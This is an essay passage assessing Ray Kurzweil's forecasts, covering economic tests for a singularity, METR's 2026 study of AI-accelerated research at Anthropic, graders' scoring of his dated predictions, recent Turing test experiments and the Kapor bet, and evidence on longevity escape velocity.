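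A small difference in the price elasticity of demand makes a large difference to computing's share of spending. Suppose that share is 5 per cent, the price of computing falls a thousandfold and total spending stays the same. At an elasticity of 1.2, people buy about 4,000 times as much computing, and its share rises to about 20 per cent. At 0.8, they buy only 250 times as much, and its share falls to just over 1 per cent. The share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin called steady growth a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

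The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He modeled an economy in which growth takes off once computers and software can easily replace other inputs, and worked out what should happen before the takeoff. For example, productivity and wages should grow faster, and consumers should spend a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest.

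Five of William Nordhaus's seven tests for an approaching singularity were negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and demand for goods that were getting cheaper was on the whole slightly inelastic, so their share of spending tended to fall. The other two tests were positive, because owners of capital were receiving a larger share of income and information technology made up a growing share of capital. But both shares were rising so slowly that a takeoff would still be many decades away.

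Nordhaus's tests are better evidence about technology as a whole than Kurzweil's chart, since he said beforehand what would count against the hypothesis. But his data predate the boom in large language models, and a real takeoff should show up early in his tests. Quiggin reissued his review in October 2026 because he thought it had anticipated the present debate, and posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). In the November version, he wrote that demand for AI was growing fast as AI became much cheaper, and asked whether it would grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, though he added that no one can tell for sure.

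In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, the amount of growth produced per researcher. They found it falling in almost every area they studied, including crop yields and medical research, whereas Kurzweil's theory implies that it should rise because each generation of researchers has better tools. Across the American economy, research productivity was halving about every thirteen years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

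Moore's law is the most awkward example for Kurzweil in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" By 2014, each doubling of chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip makers kept up the pace by doubling their research effort about every ten years. Kurzweil expected rising investment to accelerate progress, but chip makers needed it just to keep progress from slowing.

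The result from Bloom and his colleagues implies that steady progress needs ever more research, and the number of human researchers cannot grow forever. It does not show that progress must slow, however. If machines could do the research, their number could grow much faster than the human population ever has. For this reason, the debate about acceleration is now largely about AI.

### Allen's complexity brake

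In a 2011 magazine article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that the hardware Kurzweil predicted might arrive on time, but argued that it would be ready long before the software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought that to get the software, scientists would need to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

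Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually discover that it is more complicated than they had thought, and they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to make the next advance. Progress in neuroscience therefore gets harder as it goes on, even with much better scanners and computers. Bloom and his colleagues later measured a similar pattern in other fields.

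Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen overestimated how much there was to understand. He argued that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. Because the brain has hundreds of trillions of connections, most of its structure must, in his view, come from repeating a few basic patterns and from learning. He also denied that software progresses slowly, citing a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

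The algorithms in this example doubled in speed about once a year, faster than the hardware did. But this is one example from a field where progress was unusually good, and solving a known problem faster is different from finding out how to build a mind. His point about the genome is also incomplete, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand, and the genome works only through the machinery of a living cell.

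Neither side correctly predicted how AI would advance. The large language models that now do so much intellectual work learned mainly from enormous quantities of text, and their designers needed little from neuroscience. Allen and Greaves were probably right that the brain is slow to understand, but this did not hold up AI as they expected. Kurzweil was right that the software would come, but he was confident because he expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

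In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad restates the case in a more general form that does not depend on the brain. He argues against Good's claim of an intelligence explosion, which he thinks needs strong evidence because it requires growth to stay very fast for a long time. He draws on Bloom and his colleagues to argue that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, and that growth would also run into bottlenecks and physical limits.

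He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points every time its computer doubles in speed, and speed doubles at regular intervals, the program improves at a steady rather than accelerating rate. Quiggin had made a similar point about weather forecasting in 2005.

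This objection depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings describe the odds that one player beats another, and each equal gain in points multiplies those odds by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Intelligence has no known natural unit that would settle which scale is right. Thorstad's arguments from bottlenecks and from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas avoid this problem, and researchers can now test them on AI itself.

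### AI that speeds up AI research

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on computing and staffing, as well as internal test scores, including those of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

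According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of performance on tasks with checkable answers. METR judged that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

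The evidence has some large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's models had also been improving relatively slowly, so a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration. The index may be a poor guide to messier work, where answers cannot be checked automatically.

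Other evidence points to a less dramatic acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data from four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. The curves included a straight line, which means a constant pace, and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, like a mathematical singularity. The researchers found acceleration on three of the measures but not on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks.

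Two straight lines gave the best overall fit for those three measures. One covered older models. The other, two to three times as steep, covered models trained to reason at length before answering, which first appeared in 2024. This suggests that a new method raised the pace once, rather than that the pace rises continuously as on Kurzweil's curve, although several accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well.

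METR's finding is different because of the cause it proposes. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce a doubling. AI companies improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up all of the increase. Let c be the old rate of progress from computing and a the old rate from algorithms. To double the total, algorithms must improve x times as fast, where

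c + xa = 2(c + a), so x = 2 + c/a

If the two used to contribute equally, x is 3. If algorithms contributed twice as much as computing, x is 2.5.

Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, progress grows with the square root of work. Tripling the pace would therefore take nine times as much work, though she allows for a range of about four to nine times. After several months at the faster pace, researchers would also have used up the easier ideas, which she thinks raises the figure to perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as twelve, though METR gave these little weight.

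Cotra's model includes the growing difficulty that Bloom and Thorstad emphasise, but no hard bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, AI that made the thinking ten times faster would cut the total time to 55 per cent, making research only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed. A bottleneck this strict would rule out the 2.5-fold or threefold speed-up that Cotra's calculation requires. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, researchers must be reducing the wait, perhaps by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones.

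Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had reached nearly the opposite view from earlier data. They studied how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. Task length and computing power had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, AI can improve faster only if computing power grows faster, so software alone cannot drive explosive progress. METR judged that computing did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against that model, at least at one company over one year.

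METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration during the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year of faster progress would also be compatible with Thorstad's main argument, which is that growth could not stay very fast over a long period.

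### Kurzweil's law or Good's explosion?

Kurzweil can fairly say that METR's finding illustrates the idea behind his law, since researchers are using AI to build the next generation of AI. But the idea is not unique to him, and his curve does not predict what METR found. On that curve, the growth rate of computing power per dollar rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, so it takes about 57 years to double. He estimates that even the overall rate of progress doubles only once a decade. Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled in about a year, without faster growth in computing power.

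Good's intelligence explosion fits better because its speed-up comes from the machines' own work on AI. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, connects Good's paper with this evidence and reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

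METR did not observe anything close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. People at Anthropic were still directing the work, and METR reported that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. A doubling could also be a one-off gain, like the one Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. A single measurement of the pace also cannot show whether improvements have passed Yudkowsky's chain-reaction threshold.

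Repeating the measurement could show whether an explosion has started. If AI gave only a one-time boost and the next ideas are harder to find, Anthropic's pace should level off at about double its old rate or fall back towards the old rate, unless computing power grows faster. If an explosion has started, the pace should double again, in less time than the first doubling took.

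## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil has attached dates to hundreds of predictions besides the singularity, and enough of those dates have passed to judge their accuracy. His supporters put it at 86 per cent, while a strict review in 2022 put it at 7 per cent.

Kurzweil's friend Peter Diamandis cited the 86 per cent figure in an article about the forecasts and linked to Wikipedia's list of them. An engineer who blogs about computing then graded that list and got 7 per cent. Diamandis has kept the higher figure, which appears in the full title of his newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026). The newsletter offered readers an afternoon with Kurzweil if they bought 100 copies of Diamandis's new book.

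### Kurzweil's own marking

The 86 per cent is Kurzweil's own figure. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he had written in the late 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127 of the 147, or 86 per cent.

"Essentially correct" means he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. For instance, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one that would start running in 2012. That is a reasonable allowance for a forecast made ten years ahead, and it affects only 12 of the 147 predictions.

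How he interprets his own predictions affects the score much more. He had predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses, though a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing. One of his illustrations is a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, although he cited a forecast that chips stacked by one leading method would have 6 per cent of the market by 2015.

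The science journalist John Rennie had complained about this habit in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, arguing that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they are close to unfalsifiable. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small that we would wear them. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, it was already coming true, since the BlackBerry had been on sale for years.

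Rennie was less fair about Kurzweil's best-known success, his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie pointed out that the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But the newspaper article he cited also said that the same vision had proved "illusory" in the United States, so it took some judgement for Kurzweil to predict its success so soon afterwards.

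The number of predictions in the book is uncertain. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 and gave himself a score of 102, or 94 per cent. By October he had found 147, and later assessors divided the same material into 172. One passage says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives Kurzweil 50 per cent for the passage, although the half he got right was never in doubt.

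### What other people found

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had nine volunteers grade the 172 statements as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Each volunteer worked through them in a random order. The researchers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, and asked whether it would have been useful to someone in 1999 planning for the future.

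Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 27 per cent were "true" and 15 per cent "weakly true". The total, 42 per cent, is about half the score Kurzweil gave himself. Since the volunteers also allowed him two extra years, lateness explains little of the gap. They mostly disagreed with him about what he had predicted or what the world was like in 2009.

The 42 per cent figure is rough because each statement received only about three judgements, and one volunteer, who graded all 172, supplied almost a third of the total. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that this group found 30 per cent at least weakly true and 57 per cent at least weakly false, though its members did not grade the statements in random order.

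Armstrong and his co-authors still thought 42 per cent was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. They were less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own predictions, which suggested that he does not learn much from his mistakes. They advised paying more attention to his model of exponential trends than to his personal judgement.

A much larger follow-up in 2020 covered his predictions for 2019, also from the 1999 book. In it, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements. About 12 per cent of the judgements were "true" and another 12 per cent "weakly true", while just over half were "false". Kurzweil's score therefore fell from 42 per cent for his ten-year forecasts to about 24 per cent for his twenty-year ones.

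| Assessment | Year predicted | Graders | At least roughly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | Himself | 86% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, second group | 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% |
| Follow-up of 2020 | 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| Strict review of 2022 | Various, mostly 2019 | One engineer | 7% |

The engineer who calculated the 7 per cent figure counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true, and left out predictions he thought too vague to grade. By this standard, Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 out of 62 with a few arguable cases added. The engineer noted that the correct ones tended to be dull, such as the prediction that the world economy would not have collapsed by 2019.

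He also thought the 2020 study was too lenient. Its headline figures pool the individual judgements on all the predictions. If you instead average the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 come out closer to "true" than to "weakly true". A few dissenting grades can pull a prediction's average out of the top grade, but the same is true of the bottom grade, and 32 predictions still came out as "false".

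The 7 per cent figure also has problems. The engineer graded paraphrases by Wikipedia's editors, who often combined several claims in one sentence, and a strict grader fails the whole sentence if one claim is wrong. Most of the list also concerns 2019, whereas all 147 predictions behind the 86 per cent figure concern 2009. Because the lists differ in these ways, two graders who agreed on every rule would still have reached different scores.

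### Four predictions under each rule

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009, computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books. He called this essentially correct, citing e-readers and an iPod not much larger than a credit card. The strict reviewer marked a similar sentence false because only the book-sized computers were in general use. A volunteer using a five-point scale could have defended a rating of either "weakly true" or "weakly false".

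Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record practically every move they made. The volunteers gave this the second-best average grade of all 105 statements. It was a good prediction for 1999, before there were smartphones that track their owners or encrypted messaging apps. But the strict reviewer marked Wikipedia's version of the prediction false because it also said that public places and workplaces would be under surveillance everywhere.

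Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did badly under every rule. He wrote that by 2019 an artificial environment that people could feel as well as see would be "widely available and fully convincing", and that people would often prefer it for sex even with a partner nearby. Every volunteer who graded these statements called them false. They also fail under Kurzweil's allowance for lateness, since neither is true seven years later.

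He also predicted that by 2019, $4,000 in 1999 dollars would buy as much computation as a human brain performs, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That sum is nearly $8,000 today, and at the best current price for AI chips it buys less than a fifth of the target, so the prediction has failed even by Kurzweil's own standard. The strict reviewer considers raw calculations per second a meaningless measure of a computer, so he left out this prediction, which would otherwise have added to Kurzweil's failures.

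### Better on software than on bodies and habits

Kurzweil has done best on software. He said that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded his predictions for 2010 thought he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software. After skimming the predictions for 2019, the commenter thought the pattern was even stronger there. Speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived by 2019, some only just. Few people in 1999 would have expected this, given the speech and translation programs of the time.

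His hardware forecasts were weaker where they depended on new materials. He expected carbon nanotube lattices to be the main material for computing by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. He also expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019.

His forecasts about habits did badly too. He thought that by 2019 paper books would be almost obsolete, people would mostly speak and gesture to computers instead of typing, simulated teachers would do most of the teaching, and the law would forbid people to drive on highways without a computer's help. Computers could do part of each of these jobs by then, but readers liked paper, many office workers did not want to talk aloud to a machine, and schools and governments moved slowly. In 2002, Max More had warned Kurzweil about such delays.

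No single correction fits all of Kurzweil's dates. Some readers of the 2020 study suggested that he is right about what will happen but about ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. But his chess prediction was a year late, machine translation arrived roughly on time, and there is no sign yet of convincing artificial touch. It makes more sense to judge each forecast by the kind of thing it predicts. Human-level AI is mostly software, and his record on software gives more reason to trust the 2029 date than his overall score does.

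### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 1999, Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. His standard was the Turing test. As AI Impacts quotes him, he wrote in 2005 that passing it would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Alan Turing, who proposed the test, had said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity the winner chooses. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each. Both the computer and the people may invent life stories. The computer must then meet two conditions:

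- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect mimic would often fail the second condition. The judges could only rank the candidates at random, so the computer would meet the condition in just 9 trials out of 16, about 56 per cent, because even a real person who seems no more human than the others will often finish in the bottom half. The first condition is easier, because a perfect mimic fools at least two judges 84 per cent of the time if each judge picks out one candidate as the machine.

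The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. A perfect mimic would have a 92 per cent chance of meeting the ranking condition at least once in three trials, but only an 18 per cent chance of meeting it in all three, so the number required could decide the bet. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third will settle this and other details.

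Kurzweil has also prepared a defence in case he loses. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argued in his 2010 essay that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct", because his critics expect machines to take centuries to pass, if they ever do. This is a fair reply to those critics, but Kurzweil took up forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, and a company that planned for 2029 might not survive until 2033.

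### Recent Turing tests

Chatbots have already passed shorter versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each judge five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions the figure was 36 per cent, too low to pass.

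Jones and Bergen's judges had only five minutes to split between two conversations, so the pair later extended the games to 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and judges took the coached machine for the human 59 per cent of the time. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from people, and that anyone talking to strangers online should be less confident that those strangers are human.

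Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result when they set no time limit. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran the parlour game that Turing had used as his benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37. The machine therefore failed badly by Turing's standard. But it was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and the researchers had told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences, which did little to disguise it.

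The most recent games are also the longest, at 30 to 100 minutes each. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because it had seen much less Finnish than English. They asked the model to write its own instructions. In 36 games, judges identified the machine correctly 17 times, chose wrongly 16 times and were undecided 3 times. Many judges went wrong by assuming that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

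This is closer to Kapor's conditions, but the judges asked only about five questions each, and they were answering another judge's questions during the same session. The sample of 36 games is also small. Even judges who could spot the machine 60 per cent of the time would usually get results that couldn't be distinguished from guessing. A two-hour interview with a judge chosen for the job, who can return to an earlier answer and press on it, would be considerably harder for the machine.

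No computer has yet won Kurzweil the bet. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil did not accept the claim. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he was right. In September 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning.

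### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil has not changed his predicted date for AGI. Diamandis reported early in 2026 that Kurzweil still thought it was three years away. Many people already thought this was cautious, and AI progress during the rest of the year made it look more so. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

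Whether this is AGI depends on the definition, and companies have a financial stake in the answer. Temtsin and colleagues mention a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over what the term means in their $13 billion contract.

If AGI means passing a short Turing test, it arrived in 2025. That is a weak definition, because GPT-4.5 could pass for a young stranger who used slang long before AI could do original mathematics. The Kapor test is stronger, but it requires a machine to hide its abilities for two hours by answering slowly and pretending not to know things. A machine that can settle famous conjectures might therefore fail because it is bad at imitating human limits.

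Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a test based on work instead of conversation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI could do a list of tasks by 2029, and other people raised the stake to $500,000. Musk did not reply. One task is to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI now does this for many research-level proofs, but the task requires it to handle any proof. Another is to write long programs without bugs from a description in plain language. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but that doesn't show that it can reliably write code without bugs. A third is to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a robot as well as intelligence, so progress in mathematics is little evidence of progress on this task.

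The most demanding common definition of human-level AI is a machine that can do all the intellectual work a person can do. AI does not meet it yet, since people were still directing the research at Anthropic when METR studied the company in 2026. AI is much better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others, so no single date will mark when it matches them. Still, three years remain before Kurzweil's date, and progress has been speeding up. His date now looks about right, and if it is wrong, it could as easily be too late as too early.

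This is the best forecast of his career, but it is better evidence of his skill as a forecaster than of his method. The hardware he was counting on is still far too expensive, and the software did not come from copying the brain. The companies compensated by spending many billions of dollars on data centres, which his calculation did not require.

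## Can ageing be outrun?

Kurzweil's hope of living to see 2045 depends on his forecast that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity by about 2032, but his forecasts about the body have been much less accurate than his forecasts about software. Aubrey de Grey, whom Harari pairs with Kurzweil, had worked out the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). De Grey compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper upward.

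### What escape velocity requires

A person with 30 years left to live would normally use up one of them each year. If medical progress gives back 0.3 years for every year lived, they lose only 0.7 years annually. They have 23 years left after a decade and none after about 43 years, so they live 13 years longer than they would have otherwise. If medicine gives back 1.1 years instead, they have 31 years left after a decade and 40 after a century.

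A person can live a very long time without reaching escape velocity, which is a gain of one year of remaining life expectancy per year. At a steady gain of 0.9 years per year, someone with 30 years left would live another 300. All these figures are averages, and some people would die early at any rate of progress.

De Grey defined the threshold by death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two effects cancel, and a person who turns 81 faces the same risk as they did at 80. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent risk would live another 20 years on average if that risk stayed constant, compared with about nine if medicine made no further progress.

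The same arithmetic explains why ordinary medicine adds so little life at old ages. The risk of death rises by 10 per cent with each year of age, so it doubles in about seven years. Halving everyone's risk would therefore make a person of 80 as safe as a person of 73 is now, and add only about seven years of life. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so a complete cure would add about three years.

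De Grey thought people could cross the threshold in large steps. A first set of treatments that lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent would give people about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop treatments that added another 30 per cent. He concluded that if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The older of the two would already be frail when the first treatments arrived, and would spend many years at high risk while waiting for better ones.

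This argument assumes that the second set of treatments arrives on time. The first set would presumably repair the easiest damage and leave the harder damage for later. People would also develop problems that appear only at 130 or 140, which nobody can study in advance because nobody has lived that long.

### Two kinds of life expectancy

Escape velocity concerns remaining life expectancy, but most published figures are for life expectancy at birth, and the two can change by very different amounts. If one baby in ten dies on its first day and the other nine live to 80, life expectancy at birth is 72. If doctors learn to save the tenth baby, life expectancy at birth rises to 80, but a person of 79 still has one year left.

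Kurzweil conflated the two when he first forecast the threshold. In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) said that human longevity had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now growing by almost half a year every year. He predicted that we would be "adding more than a year every year within ten years". Much of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, and gains from that source cannot continue once nearly all children survive.

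Kurzweil's deadline for escape velocity was 2012, but American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years over that decade. In his interview with BBC Science Focus about his 2024 book, he put escape velocity at "around 2029 to 2035", and by October 2025 his estimate was roughly 2032. He has kept his dates for human-level AI and the singularity for decades, but he has moved his date for escape velocity by 20 years.

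The claim has also become narrower. In 2002 Kurzweil said that "we" would all gain the extra years, but he now limits the first gains to people who are diligent about their health. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to check, because national death records do not show who was diligent. A small group could in principle reach escape velocity without visibly changing the average.

### What the death records show

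S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), argued in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed about 85, even if medicine advanced faster. In a 2024 paper, his team checked this prediction against data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*.

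That is about 0.22 years per year. Olshansky uses the term "radical life extension" for a gain of three years per decade, or 0.3 years per year, which was the pace for most of the twentieth century. He considers even this rate implausible, though it is less than a third of the one Kurzweil expects.

Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, where most of the improvement had come late. In Hong Kong, which has the highest life expectancy, Olshansky's team expected 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. Olshansky compares medicine to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which each mole is a disease and the moles come up faster as people get older.

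Olshansky's team also calculated that, with radical life extension, about a fifth of women in Japan would live past 120 and 6 per cent would reach 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find these figures ridiculous, but people who already expect longevity escape velocity will not.

Olshansky's figures are for period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of people of all ages in a single year. Nobody lives a whole life under one year's death rates. Cohort life expectancy follows the people born in a particular year until they die, so researchers have to forecast how long those still alive will live. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to make these forecasts for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

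For people born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave a slower rise for later cohorts, between 0.22 and 0.29 years, which is 37 to 52 per cent less. None of those cohorts is forecast to reach an average of 100.

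Forecasts of this kind have sometimes been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods underestimated how long these people lived, but generally not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. The researchers also tested a scenario in which death rates fell twice as fast as forecast. In Switzerland, this raised the gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well short of the 0.52 years per cohort gained before 1939.

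These results count against the expectation that the average person will live to 100, but they are weaker evidence on whether old age can be outrun. In the Swiss figures, children and teenagers account for 70 per cent of the slowdown, because so few of them now die that there is little left to gain. People over 60 contribute almost as much in the forecast (0.09 years per cohort) as they did before 1939 (0.11). On this evidence, progress against death in old age has hardly slowed, but it has not sped up either, and Kurzweil's theory requires it to.

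*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It tracks life expectancy in 450 regions across 13 western European countries from 1992 to 2019. In the tenth of regions with the lowest life expectancy, male life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the 1990s but by only 59 in the 2010s. In the tenth with the highest, the yearly gain fell only from 90 days to 77. The researchers conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limit.

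The study's evidence for women is weaker, since their annual gain in life expectancy in the leading regions fell from 60 days to 44. The leading regions also change from year to year. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, and some of that rise may reflect healthier, richer people moving in. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that the longest-lived Europeans have reached a limit.

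In the 2010s, the probability of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by 1.4 per cent a year for both sexes. De Grey's threshold is a fall of about 10 per cent a year, so progress at those ages would have to become roughly seven times as fast to reach it.

### Why believers are not persuaded

People who expect much longer lives reply that these trends reflect a different kind of medicine. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, a blog post responding to Olshansky, argues that doctors have so far treated the diseases of old age one at a time, with marginal results, and that an industry that attacked the causes of ageing should do much better over several decades. The post admits that hardly any such treatments have reached patients and that nobody knows how well the first ones will work.

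The reply is sound but limited. Extrapolating a trend works only while its causes stay the same, and Bonnet and colleagues give an example of the causes changing. In the 1960s many experts thought that death rates could not fall much further, because doctors had nearly eliminated the main infectious diseases. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then lowered death rates substantially.

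Olshansky largely agrees. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research into slowing ageing itself. His paper calls further radical life extension implausible unless new technologies slow ageing. Both sides therefore expect small gains from existing methods but differ over how soon new ones will work. De Grey wrote in 2004 that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. The demographers' results do not refute de Grey, but a forecast for 2032 needs treatments that are already close to working.

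### Repairing damage in mice

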